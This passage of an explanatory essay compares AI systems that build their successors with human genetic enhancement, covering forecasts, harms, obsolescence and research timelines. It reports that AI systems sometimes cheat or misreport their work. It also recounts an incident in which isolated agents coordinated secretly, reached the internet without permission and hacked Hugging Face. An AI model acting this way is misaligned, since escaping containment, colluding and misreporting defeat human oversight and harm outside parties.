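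Other evidence is mixed. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choosing the next step in a project, models from 2025 did better half the time, and a model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, though only for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport what they did. Most productivity estimates come from the people who use the tools, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether the tools made them faster or slower.

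This evidence of feedback is much stronger than any from human enhancement. No drug, implant or genetic test has done a quarter of the work of developing its successor. However, AI has not yet visibly caused runaway progress, and most of the figures come from companies that sell AI.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they cover different events. In August 2025, METR published a survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system powerful enough to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

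These forecasts can all be sensible at once. A system might be able to build its successor but take as long as people do, in which case growth would not triple. Clark also made his forecast nine months later, after AI systems had improved considerably. He knows more than most forecasters about what happens inside an AI company, but he may be biased because he helped to found one.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described three futures. In the first, progress stalls because the trends level off or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no sign of levelling off. In the second, people keep control of the direction of research while AI lets a company of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems develop their successors on their own. The second future resembles Sparrow's assumption about enhancement.

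Growth has not levelled off so far, but that is only weak evidence that it won't stall. The earlier growth model showed that curves with very different endings can be almost identical for decades. For the same reason, the lack of a runaway so far is little evidence of what would happen if AI took over the remaining human work.

### The benefits and harms of a powerful AI

Forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion invite the kind of speculation that Sparrow complained about, so they should also use the same assumptions for benefits and harms. Saying that AI systems will use great powers only for good adds an assumption about who controls them. Someone who expects a catastrophe should likewise consider whether AI could help prevent it.

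Chan and colleagues mostly follow this rule. They expect an explosion to bring forward medical cures and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing. They also expect it to bring forward biological and cyber attacks and make it easier for one state or company to overpower others. They allow that AI could speed up safety research, and that superhuman systems might change the world slowly because physical experiments and supply chains take time. The possibility of slow change should lower expectations of the benefits as well as the harms.

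AI might help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but the effects need not be equal, because a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The order of events matters too, as it did with cognitive and moral enhancement. If AI systems that can design viruses arrive before adequate safeguards, safeguards developed later will not help the first victims.

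The debate about loss of control is also less speculative than the one about envy and moral enhancement, because there is some evidence to draw on. In 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests and meant them to work in isolation. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this incident, the possibility that a superintelligent system would escape human control is not purely imaginary, though the incident does not show that one would.

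### Obsolescence through AI

AI also changes Sparrow's argument about obsolescence. Danaher wrote in 2019 that robotics and AI were a "far more tangible, credible and immediate threat" than genetic enhancement. Machines had already replaced people in much of farming, manufacturing and clerical work, and had begun to compete with them in medical diagnosis and legal research. AI's progress since then has strengthened his case, and no genetically enhanced person has yet entered the labour market.

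Being surpassed by AI would feel different from being surpassed by younger, enhanced people. In Sparrow's rat race, each cohort has two or three good years before younger people surpass it. If AI systems surpass people of every age, the young would lose even that brief advantage, and a 22-year-old may be no better off than a 50-year-old. People would also have less reason to envy each other.

Danaher considers whether people might enhance themselves to keep up with machines. He doubts that it would work, given the state of the technology. The 25-year delay supports his doubt, because a child whose parents chose an embryo to compete with today's AI would have to compete with the AI of the 2050s.

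He concludes that people should stop measuring the value of a life by what it produces. They could then enhance other abilities, such as playfulness or mindfulness, and becoming obsolete at work might become an opportunity. This is an attractive reply to Sparrow's fear that people will seem like outdated products. But people without jobs would still need a way to pay for food, and that depends on the political will that Sparrow doubted.

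### Enhanced researchers and the AI timetable

Enhancement could still affect AI by changing the people who develop it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that people enhanced through embryo selection could speed up science once they were old enough to take part. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that more intelligent researchers would probably develop superintelligent AI sooner, but would also be better at working out how to control it. He thought the second effect might matter more, because controlling it might depend on foresight and insight, with little room for trial and error.

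The evidence about computing power gives his argument some support. If a shortage of computing power holds back AI development, more intelligent researchers will not speed it up much. They could make a larger difference to theoretical work on safety, which needs less computing power. But much safety research consists of experiments on large models, and enhanced people would not necessarily choose to work on safety.

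Timing is a more serious problem. If parents select an embryo in 2027, the child would become a researcher in about 2052, based on the earlier estimate of 25 years from conception.

| Year | Enhanced child | Forecasts about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | embryo selected | |
| 2028 | born | 60% chance by year's end of a system that could build its successor (Clark) |
| 2029 | aged 1 | 8% to 20% chance that growth in effective compute has tripled in speed (METR's survey) |
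| 2052 | begins research | |

Even a prodigy would not begin research until 2043, at age 15. If Clark is right, embryo selection will have no influence on the first AI systems that can build their successors. It could matter only if AI takes decades longer than he expects, or if people stop developing AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. They suggest augmenting human intelligence in the meantime, so that more capable people can look for a safe way forward.

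If AI development were halted, human enhancement would no longer have to outpace it, but the halt would have to last a long time. If it began in 2027 and collapsed after ten years, the first children from embryos selected in 2027 would be nine. If it lasted until 2052, they could begin work, but there would be few of them, and with current methods their average gain would be below 10 IQ points. Larger gains would probably require iterated embryo selection. If that became possible in 2040, the first researchers to benefit would start work in about 2065.

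Enhancing adults would avoid this delay, but today's drugs and implants would contribute little. Increasingly, the tools that help adult researchers most are AI systems, and a halt strict enough to satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares would probably also stop many of these systems from improving.

AI might instead speed up human enhancement. Chan and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that AI systems could help develop brain implants that let people think and coordinate much faster. Better AI might also help geneticists find the variants that affect intelligence. Adults could use the implants at once if surgeons could fit them safely, but better embryo selection would still face the 25-year delay.
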